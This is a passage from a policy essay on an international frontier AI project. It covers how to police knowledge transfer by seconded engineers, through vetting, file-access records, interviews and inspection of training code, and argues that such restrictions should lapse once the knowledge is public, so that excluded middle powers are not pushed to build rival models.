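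If the members allowed the original secondment as an exception, the full set of rules would be worth the trouble. Reviewers could examine the engineer's employer, funding and next job. The host could record which files the engineer opened, and inspectors could interview the engineer every year. These checks are practical for 50 people but not for 50,000. The best evidence of a breach would probably come from the home country's data centre. If inspectors found the host's unpublished method in the training code there, that would be stronger evidence than a suspicion about what the engineer remembered. They would still have to rule out the possibility that the home team had discovered the method independently.

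The restrictions should end once the knowledge is public or obsolete, which in this field may take only a year or two. A permanent ban would also give excluded states a reason to work around the agreement. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers could build competitive frontier models by pooling their compute, talent and data. If they did so because the leading states had refused to teach them, the world would have another frontier developer, and its engineers would not have agreed to any restrictions.
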